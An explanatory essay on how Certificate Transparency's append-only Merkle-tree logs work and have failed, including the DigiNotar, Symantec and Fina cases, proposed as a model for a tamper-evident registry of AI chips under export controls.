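# Certificate Transparency and append-only logs as a model for compute registries

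## What a tamper-evident log is and what a chip registry would record

A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and, in some versions, where they are. These chips are specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed registries chiefly to help enforce export controls, the US rules that limit sales of such chips to China and some other countries, and to let states check one another's compliance with a future agreement on AI.

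Certificate Transparency is a set of public logs, run by several organisations, of the certificates that web browsers use to tell a genuine website from an impostor. Anyone can read the logs and check that an operator (an organisation that runs a log) has not altered or removed an old entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification of the system, that the same mechanism would work for any binary data, provided someone sets rules for what may be logged. A list of chip sales is binary data, so the method could in principle be used for a chip registry.

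A chip registry is attractive because records of who holds AI chips are now scattered among many record-keepers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a US rule of 16 November 2026 under which chip exporters, foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) and data centres must each investigate their own customers, down to indirect owners. Each firm therefore builds up its own file. The fullest one probably belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced AI chips. The Substack author nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that the company must have an archive of every such chip, which is a reasonable inference from industry practice.

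Proposals for a proper registry tend to keep a single custodian. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, whether the US export-control agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a centralised, "tamper-proof" database. Good security can keep intruders out of such a database but does much less against the people who run it, and nacicankaya points out that access controls and backups do not stop a determined insider with state backing. The evidence for that worry at TSMC is indirect. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of process secrets, which involves copying files rather than changing them.

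Outsiders have little data for checking a custodian's records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the number of chips sold from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage, because the public data are fragmentary. Epoch AI also publishes a dataset of chip owners, which gives estimates by owner, chip type and period but has no records of individual chips. If a custodian quietly changed the record of one sale, these totals would not show it. An honest custodian also has no way to prove that it left the records alone.

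### What one entry would contain

A registry entry would describe one event in the life of one chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists possession, transfer and decommissioning as the events to report, an outline that goes back to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) covers much the same events, from fabrication to data centre to destruction. The entry for a sale would mainly record the chip's identifier, the seller, the buyer, the date and the place. Some versions add the buyer's declared use.

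The identifier matters most, because it is the only item that ties the entry to a particular chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treated whether a unique identifier could be added cheaply to each chip as an open question. According to nacicankaya, existing factory practice largely settles it. During testing, factories burn an electronic chip ID (ECID) into tiny one-way fuses on the chip. The ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on that wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone trying to disguise a chip could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to a number of their choosing without rebuilding the circuit.

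Seller and buyer should both confirm the entry for a transfer, because a seller acting alone could claim to have passed on chips that never left its warehouse. The essay *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance*, which makes this argument, suggests a deadline of about seven days for reporting a transfer and would have the registry record rentals, losses, thefts and destruction as well as sales. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit's proposal for verifying rules on AI training, starts tracking earlier, at the factory. Whoever last held a missing wafer would be responsible for it, and once a chip reached its final owner, its identifier would go into a directory under that owner's name.

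All of these schemes involve updating the record when a chip changes hands. In an append-only log, an operator can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one without detection. The operator therefore records a resale or corrects a mistake by adding a new entry. A chip's current holder is the buyer in the latest entry that mentions it.

### From eight transfers to one number

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by using a cryptographic hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any piece of data into a short string of set length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the data, assuming nobody can find two different inputs with the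 same hash. The log's security depends on that assumption.

Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so the example below uses three-digit fingerprints. A toy rule combines two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last three digits. The firms, chips and entry fingerprints are invented.

| Entry | Chip | Seller | Buyer | Date | Place | Fingerprint |
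|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-017 | Chipmaker | Distributor | 3 March | Taipei | 412 |
| 2 | A-018 | Chipmaker | Server builder | 3 March | Taipei | 185 |
| 3 | A-017 | Distributor | Cloud firm | 20 March | Singapore | 637 |
| 4 | A-019 | Chipmaker | Cloud firm | 2 April | Dublin | 290 |
| 5 | A-018 | Server builder | University | 9 April | Toronto | 518 |
| 6 | A-020 | Chipmaker | Distributor | 11 April | Singapore | 764 |
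| 7 | A-017 | Cloud firm | Reseller | 30 May | Singapore | 139 |
| 8 | A-020 | Distributor | Cloud firm | 4 June | Frankfurt | 903 |

The operator combines the fingerprints in pairs. Entries 1 and 2 give 3 × 412 + 7 × 185 = 2,531, hence 531. The other pairs give 941, 902 and 738. The operator then pairs the results in the same way until one number is left:

```
                        644
                /                 \
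            180                     872
          /     \                 /     \
       531       941           902       738
      /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
    412   185 637   290     518   764 139   903
     1     2   3     4       5     6   7     8
```

This structure is a Merkle tree, and the number at the top, 644, is its root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce a tree head, which is a fingerprint of the log's whole contents at that moment.

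Suppose a new export rule took effect on 10 March, and someone with database access changes the sale date in entry 3 from 20 March to 5 March so that the sale appears to predate the rule. The fingerprint of entry 3 changes, say from 637 to 751. The number above it changes from 941 to 283, the next from 180 to 574, and the root from 644 to 826. Anyone who wrote down 644 before the change and recomputes the root from the list will see that the list no longer matches the old tree head.

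Real logs, unlike the toy version, add a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of fingerprints before hashing. Without these bytes, someone could take a pair of fingerprints from the middle of the tree and present it as an entry.

### Checking the log without reading all of it

Recomputing the root takes the whole list, which is impractical for a customs officer checking one chip. The officer can instead use an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes showing that one entry is in the log behind a given tree head. For entry 3 the proof is 290, 531 and 872, the neighbours of the path from that entry to the root. The officer fingerprints the entry to get 637, combines 637 with 290 to get 941, combines 531 with 941 to get 180, and combines 180 with 872 to get 644. This matches the tree head, so the entry is in the log. The same steps applied to the backdated entry give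 826, which does not match.

An inclusion proof cannot show that an entry is still current, which matters more for chips than for certificates. The proof for entry 3 shows that the cloud firm bought chip A-017, and it stays valid after the firm sells the chip in entry 7. To check that the firm still has the chip, the officer needs every entry about A-017. *Transparency Logs*, a guide from transparency.dev, which publishes log software, warns that an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned all the matching entries. To be sure of having them all, the officer has to download the whole log. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes one remedy, which is to add searchable labels to the tree so that the operator can prove that search results are complete. A chip registry would need something similar.

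A consistency proof is a short list of hashes that shows a reader who holds an old tree head that a later one extends it without changing it. If a ninth transfer arrives with the fingerprint 476, the log has nine entries. The tree splits its entries at the largest power of two smaller than their number, which here is eight, so the old tree stays whole on the left and entry 9 stands alone on the right. The new root is 3 × 644 + 7 × 476 = 5,264, which reduces to 264. The consistency proof is the single number 476, because a reader who holds the old root, 644, needs nothing else to compute 264. If the operator had backdated entry 3 before adding the ninth, the new root would be 810, which doesn't match the 264 the reader computes from 644 and 476.

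The toy rule also shows why a real log needs a cryptographic hash function. An operator with the altered log could send 554 in place of 476. Since 3 × 644 + 7 × 554 = 5,810, the reader would still arrive at 810 and would not notice the change unless they also checked entry 9. Finding 554 takes a minute of school algebra, but with a sound cryptographic hash there is no known way to work backwards to a number that fits.

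Most consistency proofs contain more than one hash because the old log's size is seldom a power of two. Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven, where the proof has four hashes. Two of them rebuild the old root, and all four together rebuild the new one. For a log of *n* entries, the proof has at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes.

The method is practical because proof size grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so each doubling of the log adds only one hash. Ten million lies between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so an inclusion proof in a log of ten million entries needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a consistency proof needs at most 25. An inclusion proof in a log of a billion entries would need at most 30. Ten million is a sensible order of magnitude for a chip registry. Epoch AI puts the world's stock of AI computing capacity at more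 than 15 million H100-equivalents, a measure based on Nvidia's H100 chip, though the number of physical chips will differ. Earlier tamper-evident logs mostly used a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, so a checker had to go through every record from the one being checked to the latest. Crosby and Wallach estimated that such a chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million. Their tree, which certificate logs use with small changes, needed 3 KB.

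### Integrity, completeness and a single history

Three different properties go by the name of a trustworthy log, and the mathematics secures them very unequally.

Integrity means that no one has altered or deleted an entry since it was made. Hashes and proofs can show this only to a reader who holds an earlier tree head. Someone who first sees the log today cannot tell whether the operator rewrote it yesterday. For this reason, nacicankaya advises TSMC to publish a root for its chip list now, and a new one with each batch, while keeping the list itself secret. This would cost almost nothing, and a root published before a dispute is stronger evidence than one published during it.

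A tamper-evident log cannot prove completeness, meaning that everything that should have been entered was entered. If the chipmaker sells a chip A-021 off the books, the eight entries above still produce 644 and every proof still checks out. Certificate logs get round the problem because browsers refuse certificates that come without evidence of logging. For chips, the assurance would have to come from counting at the source. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests monitoring production lines, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre size or below. Sastry and colleagues likewise think it would be very hard to build a factory for unregistered "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Both points are persuasive about the making of chips, but they don't help with a later sale that nobody reports, after which the log still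 lists the previous owner. For such cases, Shavit's paper proposes inspecting a random sample of chips.

nacicankaya considers the possibility that TSMC's list was already false when the company first published its root, and finds it contrived: somebody would have had to hide chips before governments had much reason to want them hidden, and without a whistleblower. That seems right for chips already made. It is less comforting about future ones, since the more a registry matters, the better the reason for keeping chips out of it.

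A complete log can still contain lies, as transparency.dev points out, so someone who understands the entries has to read them to find the false ones. A website's owner can recognise a certificate it never requested. The nearest equivalent for chips is a buyer who finds its name on a purchase it never made, but a shell company set up to receive the chips would not object to its entry.

The remaining property is that all readers see the same history. An operator who shows different histories to different readers creates a split view. Suppose the operator keeps two copies of the log, one with the true entry 3 and one with the backdated entry. It gives one government the tree head 644 and another the tree head 826. When entry 9 arrives, their new heads are 264 and 810. Each government receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, and this can go on for years. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge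 that their checks do not catch such an operator, so readers must treat each log as a trusted third party until some further mechanism can detect split views.

Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* illustrates what that mechanism would have to achieve with a giant laser that writes every entry on the face of the moon, where everyone sees the same text. Without such a laser, readers have to compare tree heads. Two different heads for the same eight-entry log, both signed by the operator, prove to any third party that the operator cheated, and the operator cannot disown them. But someone has to bring the two heads together. This can be done by witnesses, independent parties that sign a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one they signed.

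### Detecting a change and preventing one

A tamper-evident log does not stop anybody from changing a record. Crosby and Wallach aim only to detect changes, because they consider prevention impractical when the records sit on a machine the cheat controls. Detection depends on people checking the log. If an operator knows that nobody will ever examine a particular tree head, it can tamper with whatever that head covers and nobody will find out. transparency.dev compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras with nobody watching the screens. The footage helps to reconstruct the theft, but only long after the goods have gone.

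Detecting a change does not restore the original data. A reader who holds 644 and receives the altered list learns that the list is wrong, but not that entry 3 was changed or what its date used to be. Recovering the date requires that somebody kept a copy. The cloud firm in the example need only save its own entry, the three numbers 290, 531 and 872, and the signed tree head. With those it could prove the original date of the sale even if the operator wiped the whole database. The distributor could do the same, as could a regulator that asked for the proof at the time of sale.

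The value of a late discovery depends on what people can still do about it. An issuer can revoke a bad certificate, and browsers can stop trusting the issuer. But a chip that reached the wrong data centre under a falsified record keeps working after the falsification is discovered, and investigators learn from the proof only which record to distrust.

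## How Certificate Transparency checks the companies that issue web certificates

A certificate authority is an organisation, usually a company, that issues certificates for websites. A certificate is a statement, signed by the authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the key. Before signing, the authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the address, typically by asking the applicant to place an agreed code on the site or in its records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is on a list that the browser's maker keeps.

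Any authority on that list can issue a certificate for any web address, so every site is about as safe as the weakest authority. Even if a bank buys all its certificates from one careful authority, browsers will accept a certificate in the bank's name from any other authority on the list.

In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One of them, made on 10 July, covered every address under google.com. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it had found, but did not tell the public. It had missed the Google certificate, which came to light only at the end of August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because Chrome had a short built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's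 sites, a protection that almost no other site had. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false Google certificate, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt in September.

Fox-IT also found serial numbers in DigiNotar's databases that matched no certificate it knew of, so nobody could say how many false certificates the hacker had made. DigiNotar had the only list of the certificates it had signed, and kept it on machines that the hacker had controlled. Soon afterwards, Google engineers including Ben Laurie began work on Certificate Transparency. They wanted a list that no certificate authority kept on its own and that the owner of google.com could read.

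### One certificate's path through the system

Suppose a public library wants a certificate for its catalogue at catalogue.example. It creates a pair of keys, sends the public key to a certificate authority and shows that it controls the address.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority signs a precertificate, a draft with the same contents and a mark that makes browsers reject it, and submits this draft to several logs. The draft has to be logged first because the proof of logging is normally included in the certificate, and adding it after the authority has signed the certificate would invalidate the signature.

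Each log checks that the draft's chain of signatures leads back to an authority on the log's own list. Laurie and colleagues included this check to stop people from flooding the logs with junk. It doesn't test whether the library asked for the certificate. If the chain passes, the log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed promise that the certificate is in the log or soon will be. Apple, which vets the logs its devices recognise, gives logs of the original design at most 24 hours to add the certificate and logs of a newer design at most one minute.

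The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the library. Some authorities submit the draft to more logs than they need and use whichever SCTs come back first.

When a reader opens the catalogue, the browser checks the authority's signature and then the SCTs. The browser's maker supplies a list of recognised logs and their public keys, so the browser can verify the SCTs without contacting any log. It does not ask for an inclusion proof, which keeps connections fast but means it relies on the logs' promise to include the certificate. If there are too few valid SCTs, the connection fails.

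Meanwhile the operator adds the entry to its tree and signs a tree head that covers it. Anyone can then download the entry, and monitors do so continually. Some monitors are companies that watch the logs for thousands of customers, and others are site owners checking for their own domain names. The library's monitor compares each new entry for catalogue.example with the certificates that the library requested. If it finds one that the library didn't request, the library can have the authority revoke it, or complain to the browser makers, who can block the certificate or stop trusting the authority. The specification leaves these remedies to existing business practice.

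An SCT is also evidence against the log that signed it, because anyone who holds one can later demand an inclusion proof. An operator that cannot supply the proof has broken its promise to publish the certificate. This check works only if somebody asks for the proof. Hardenize's *certificate transparency sct auditing* points out that an operator can sign an SCT without ever publishing the entry. An authority and two log operators acting together could produce a certificate that browsers accept and no monitor sees. If the authority ran one of the logs itself, as Let's Encrypt and DigiCert do, it would need only one other log operator. This would be hard to arrange, though a government with legal power over all the parties might manage it.

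### Why authorities submit their certificates

Authorities log the certificates they sign because browsers refuse those without proof of logging. This makes the browser the relying party in this system. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires sufficient signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) with every publicly trusted certificate, and a certificate without them fails to validate. Google does not count issuing such a certificate as a breach of its rules, and it has little need to, because a customer whose visitors see an error page will find another supplier.

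Chrome's refusal to accept certificates without SCTs also constrains a dishonest authority, or a thief who has an authority's key. To use a false certificate against Chrome users, the attacker must first obtain SCTs for it, and unless the log operators collude, the certificate then appears in a public log where the domain's owner can find it. For chips, whoever can refuse unlogged ones would play the browser's role.

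The logs are close to complete for certificates that browsers accept, but they may miss many others, as a case from October 2026 illustrates. A researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had generated faulty private keys for eight of its intermediate certificates, which it uses to sign customers' certificates and software. Each key should have been a random 384-bit number, but all eight were below 256, and one was 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, described recovering all eight on a laptop in less than a second. Anybody who tried could therefore have signed certificates for any site since April 2025.

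According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the logs contain no entries from these intermediates for the whole period, so nobody could have attacked users of Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari, which all require SCTs. This inference is sound, provided no log operators signed SCTs and withheld the entries, because these browsers would have rejected any unlogged certificate. It is unusual to be able to rule out attacks this way after a compromise of this size. The inference doesn't extend to other software. By default, most programs that fetch data over the web, including curl and the standard tools of Python and Java, neither look for SCTs nor check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. An attacker could have deceived them with an unlogged certificate, and Helme sees no way of finding out whether anyone did.

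Browsers stop requiring SCTs when their lists of recognised logs are out of date. Chrome drops the check after 70 days without a fresh list, because an old copy would otherwise reject good certificates whose SCTs came from logs too new to be on its list. In reply to Tong (2026), *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*, the Apple engineer Bailey Basile said that Apple's devices drop the check after 60 days.

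Some customers had preferred to keep certificates out of the logs, for instance to hide the names of internal systems, and an authority could agree if browsers did not need to accept those certificates. From 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires authorities on Chrome's list to submit every precertificate to at least one recognised log before issuing the corresponding certificate. Google had previously only recommended this, within 24 hours of issuance. DigiCert's *logging public tls ssl certificates in to public ct logs* tells customers that they have not been able to opt out since 1 June.

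DigiCert describes the new rule as covering final certificates as well as precertificates, but Google's text only recommends logging the final ones. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover an authority that signs a certificate without first making a precertificate. Browsers would normally refuse such a certificate, so the gap matters mainly for the other software that eMudhra's weak keys exposed. An authority that breaks the rule can lose its place on Chrome's list, which few could survive commercially, but that penalty doesn't deter a thief with a stolen key.

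### How many operators, and how independent

If an authority needed only one SCT, it could hide a certificate with the help of one log operator. Google and Apple therefore require several SCTs from more than one operator. Google sets a minimum number of operators. Apple's policy, described in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021), instead limits how many SCTs from one operator count, with nearly the same result.

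| Rule for SCTs inside the certificate | Chrome | Apple (as posted in 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate valid up to 180 days | 2 SCTs from different logs | 2 SCTs from different logs |
| Certificate valid for longer | 3 SCTs from different logs | 3 SCTs from different logs |
| Operators | At least 2 | At most 1 SCT per operator counts for the shorter certificates, at most 2 for the longer |
| Standing of the logs | At least 1 SCT from a log currently in good standing | At least 1 SCT from a currently approved log |

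Both companies accept the remaining SCTs from logs they have since retired, as long as the log signed before its retirement, so a site stays reachable if one log fails. The third SCT gives longer-lived certificates more protection against such a failure. Fewer certificates need it now, because the industry has limited new ones to 200 days since March 2026.

At first there were so few log operators that Google required one SCT to come from a log of its own, which involved Google in nearly every certificate on the web. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, explains that Google could drop this condition in April 2022 because it had another safeguard. Since March 2021 some copies of Chrome had been reporting a sample of the SCTs they received, so that Google could check whether the promised certificates were in the logs.

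Google defines independence between log operators fairly loosely. It counts two operators as distinct if they have separate entries in its list. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator asserts by applying that it is organisationally independent of the existing ones, and it must report any later change. The policy does not mention operators sharing a country, a cloud provider or a set of investors. Google does test the logs continually, by submitting its own certificates to see whether they appear on time and by checking that each log is consistent from every point of view. It may also remove a log at any time and for any reason. Although the system has many operators, the makers of a few browsers decide which ones to accept.

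A similar problem arises if most logs run the same software, because one flaw could disable or compromise several at once, even if their owners are independent. This was part of the reason for a condition that Google introduced in 2025. Until then, logs had followed RFC 6962, the 2013 specification, under which a server answers each reader's query separately. In a newer design, static-ct-api, the operator publishes the log as fixed files that readers download, which is cheaper to run. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced that Chrome would accept SCTs from the new logs, provided at least one SCT on each certificate still came from an RFC 6962 log. No log of the new type had yet handled as much load as Chrome's existing logs.

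Nine months later, DeBlasio (2025), writing for Google's Chrome team in *Discussion*, opened a debate on removing the condition. DeBlasio recalled that it had guarded against several untested logs failing together, given operators a reason to keep the old logs going, and given monitors time to adapt to the new format. Without it, an authority could have logged a certificate only in logs that some monitors could not yet read. By November 2025, three operators were running accepted logs of the new type, using two different programs, and many large monitors said they could read them. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt, writing in a personal capacity, agreed with dropping the condition, partly because the slow rollout would give more logs time to appear. Because browser updates spread slowly, DeBlasio estimated that authorities could safely do without the old logs from mid-March 2026 at the earliest.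 Google's current policy no longer has the condition.

Monitors matter in this debate because publishing an entry does little good if nobody's tools can read it. Google was willing to delay a cheaper design for about a year, partly to prevent logs from filling with unreadable entries.

### Symantec and 1.1.1.1

On 14 September 2015, Thawte made a precertificate, or draft certificate, for google.com that Google had not requested. Thawte was a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities in the world. The precertificate was for an extended-validation certificate, a type for which authorities run extra checks on the applicant's legal identity. Chrome had required logging only for this type since January of that year, so the precertificate went into logs run by Google and DigiCert. Google found it there and announced the discovery on 18 September.

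Symantec said its employees had created the certificate during internal testing, and it fired several of them. Its first report listed 23 test certificates for names belonging to Google, the browser maker Opera and three other organisations. Google's engineers found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. In October, after a second investigation, Symantec reported another 164 certificates covering 76 names, along with 2,458 for names that nobody had registered.

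The logs revealed the first certificate and showed that Symantec's first report was incomplete. Symantec found most of the improperly issued certificates by searching its own records, under pressure from Google. The logs could not have revealed these, because in 2015 most types of certificate did not have to be logged. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, and from the end of April 2018 Chrome required the same for new certificates from all authorities.

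The second case was much worse. Cloudflare, an internet company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who held the matching keys and could intercept a user's traffic might have posed as the service and seen which sites the user looked up. Only software that trusted Fina was at risk, mainly Microsoft's. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust it. Fina attributed the certificates to an error in internal testing and said that the keys had never left its control. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse.

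The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in early September 2025, when outsiders reported them, about eighteen months after Fina issued the first. Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and offers its customers alerts about new certificates. By its own account, its alerts did not work for certificates that name an IP address, it had not filtered the alerts well enough for its staff to keep up with them, and it had not turned them on for all its names because they were too noisy.

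Logging therefore leads to detection only if someone is watching the logs for the right names. Google caught Thawte's certificate within four days because someone there was watching for that name. Cloudflare's case took a year and a half to come to light, although the entries were just as public, because nobody was effectively watching for them. False certificates are easy to miss among so many entries, since Let's Encrypt alone issues millions of certificates a day. These two cases are also weak evidence of the overall detection rate, because they can't include false certificates that nobody has noticed.

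In both cases, the logs did ensure that the evidence was still there when somebody looked. Once outsiders had pointed to a few of Fina's certificates, Cloudflare could work out the full set and its dates, which nobody could do after the DigiNotar breach.

### Who can tell that a certificate is wrong

A log entry does not show whether the owner of the address wanted the certificate. Laurie and colleagues therefore expect detection to come mainly from the parties named in certificates. Google's *Certificate Transparency*, the documentation for Chrome's developers, likewise gives site operators the job of spotting unauthorised certificates, and leaves browser makers and the wider public to check whether authorities follow their own stated practices.

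In September 2026, attackers took over the organizations that run the national domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed the DNS records of sites under those domains and then applied for certificates for the sites. The certificate authorities' usual check succeeded because the attackers controlled the records. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says there is no reason to think that the authorities did anything wrong. The false certificates were valid in every technical respect, so outsiders could not have identified them by their form, and only the site owners knew that they had not applied for them.

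Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* reconstructed the dates for Google's names from the logs. Let's Encrypt issued certificates for google.com.gh and youtube.com.gh on 22 September, and the authorities revoked them four days later. Certificates it issued on 25 September for names in Sierra Leone lasted until 1 October. That is quick compared with the 1.1.1.1 case, but an attacker who controls a site's DNS records can do a lot of harm in four days. Most of the certificates in each attack appeared within about ninety minutes.

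Outsiders could help once they knew what pattern to look for. After blocking the certificates for its own names, Google searched the logs for other victims, found several, including major brands, and blocked the certificates for their names too. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the news site iTnews counted 32 certificates by comparing the logs with Chrome's public blocklist.

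People with no stake in a domain name can also find suspicious certificates in the logs. In January 2017 the security researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found a group of odd Symantec certificates. Some were for example.com, a name reserved for use in documentation, whose holder had not authorised them. After the inquiry that followed, Google concluded that Symantec had failed to ensure proper checks on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec disputed this and said it had wrongly issued 127. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018. Ayer's search started the process that ended the business of one of the largest authorities, but it did so only because the certificates looked like tests, and a competent forger would make them look ordinary.

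Google now advises owners to monitor the logs for every name they hold, and to publish DNS records stating which authorities may issue certificates for them. Honest authorities check those records before signing. The records might not have stopped the September attackers, who could rewrite DNS records at will, so the owners' best chance was to notice the new log entries. Large companies register their names under dozens of national endings and leave many of them unused, and they are least likely to read alerts for the unused ones.

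## How certificate logs have failed

Site owners can find false certificates only while the logs work, and logs break fairly often. In October 2025, Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counted 23 failures since 2016, 16 of which were fatal to the log. Ayer, who found the odd Symantec certificates, also runs a monitoring service called Cert Spotter.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
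|---|---|---|
| The operator signed an SCT but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The operator added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| A signed tree head was inconsistent with the log | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry contradicted itself | 1 | 1 |
| The log's signing key was no longer secret | 1 | 1 |

Ayer blames six failures on unsuitable databases and six on accepting certificates faster than the log could add them to its tree. Four more have no known cause, but Ayer suspects the same backlog. Two came from configuration mistakes, two from a single flipped bit each, one from manual administration and one from an operator having too few resources. Only one, the exposed key, was a security compromise.

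None of the 23 failures involved an operator caught rewriting its log. This is good evidence that most failures are accidents, but weaker evidence that nobody has cheated, because a split view shown to one victim would probably never be listed.

### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

Operators divide their logs by certificate expiry date, and DigiCert's Yeti 2022 held certificates due to expire in 2022. Early on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter recomputed the root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and it didn't match the one DigiCert had signed.

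*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Ayer's post on the blog agwa.name, describes a failure in a DigiCert log. The correct hash of entry 65,562,066 was missing from the tree. DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before DigiCert signed the tree head. Ayer flipped each of the correct hash's 256 bits in turn until one result matched the tree. The hash should have begun with the byte b7 but began with b6 in the tree.

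This test also ruled out the worst suspicion, that DigiCert was hiding a false certificate at that position. If it had been, the tree would have contained that certificate's hash, and the chance that two unrelated hashes differ by a single bit is negligible.

The toy log of chip sales shows why DigiCert could not repair the damage. Suppose an error changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 637 to 636 just before the operator signs. The number above it becomes 938, the next becomes 159, and the operator signs a root of 581. Entry 3 is still correct, so everyone who downloads the list computes a root of 644 and sees a mismatch. With a real hash function, the operator could not find an altered entry 3 that produces the faulty fingerprint. Signing a second tree head with the correct root would create two conflicting heads for the same eight entries, which is the same evidence that would show an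 operator had cheated. Later tree heads can't fix the error either, because each must extend the faulty one.

A log can be repaired when its tree is right and only the copy shown to readers is wrong. Cloudflare corrected a fault of this kind in its Nimbus 2018 log. DigiCert could not repair another of its logs, Nessie 2024. A bit had flipped in one entry, so the entry's key no longer matched the precertificate, and correcting the entry would have changed a root that DigiCert had already signed. Google retired the log in May 2023.

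Web users did not notice these failures, because each certificate has SCTs from more than one log and browsers still count those that a log signed before its retirement. By Ayer's count, seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022 without any effect on users. Browser makers even kept counting earlier SCTs from the log with the exposed key, although a thief could have forged them, because they relied on the other logs for proof that a certificate was public.

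Careless certificate authorities have done more harm than failed logs. In December 2025, Ayer reported on agwa.name that certificates relying on either of two new DigiCert logs did not work on Apple's devices because Apple had not yet accepted those logs. The authorities could have used plenty of other logs.

### The entries that Nessie 2023 never included

Anyone who downloaded Yeti 2022 could find its fault by calculation, but the fault in DigiCert's Nessie 2023 log was not visible in the log itself. For half an hour on the evening of 1 August 2023, Nessie 2023 issued SCTs for certificates that it then failed to add. Its tree was consistent, its tree heads were valid, and the missing entries left no gap.

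Google found the problem on 6 August by checking SCTs that Chrome users had received, and Cloudflare's monitoring found it independently. Ayer supplied further examples. But Thompson (2023), in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023*, explained that Google's team could not list every affected certificate. The only trace of a missing entry is its SCT, which is inside a certificate on somebody's server. Google retired the log on 25 August, and most site operators did not have to do anything.

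A chip registry could fail the same way. If an operator signs a receipt for a sale and then loses the entry, the registry's proofs will all still verify. The buyer can discover the loss by looking up the receipt, but only if the buyer kept it and wants the sale on record.

The cause is the original design of certificate logs. When a certificate arrives, the server queues it and returns the SCT at once. A separate process adds the queued certificates to the tree up to 24 hours later. If the queue grows too fast, the operator misses that deadline. If the server loses part of the queue, the operator cannot keep promises it has already signed.

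### Signing the tree before making the promise

Ayer mainly recommends reversing the order, so that the operator returns an SCT only after it has signed and stored a tree head that covers the new entry. A log that cannot keep up would then slow down or stop accepting certificates, and authorities would use other logs, but it would not break a promise it had already made. Ayer estimates that this change, combined with simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The lower figure matches the number blamed on backlogs and databases, and the higher one seems to add the four unexplained failures and the two configuration mistakes.

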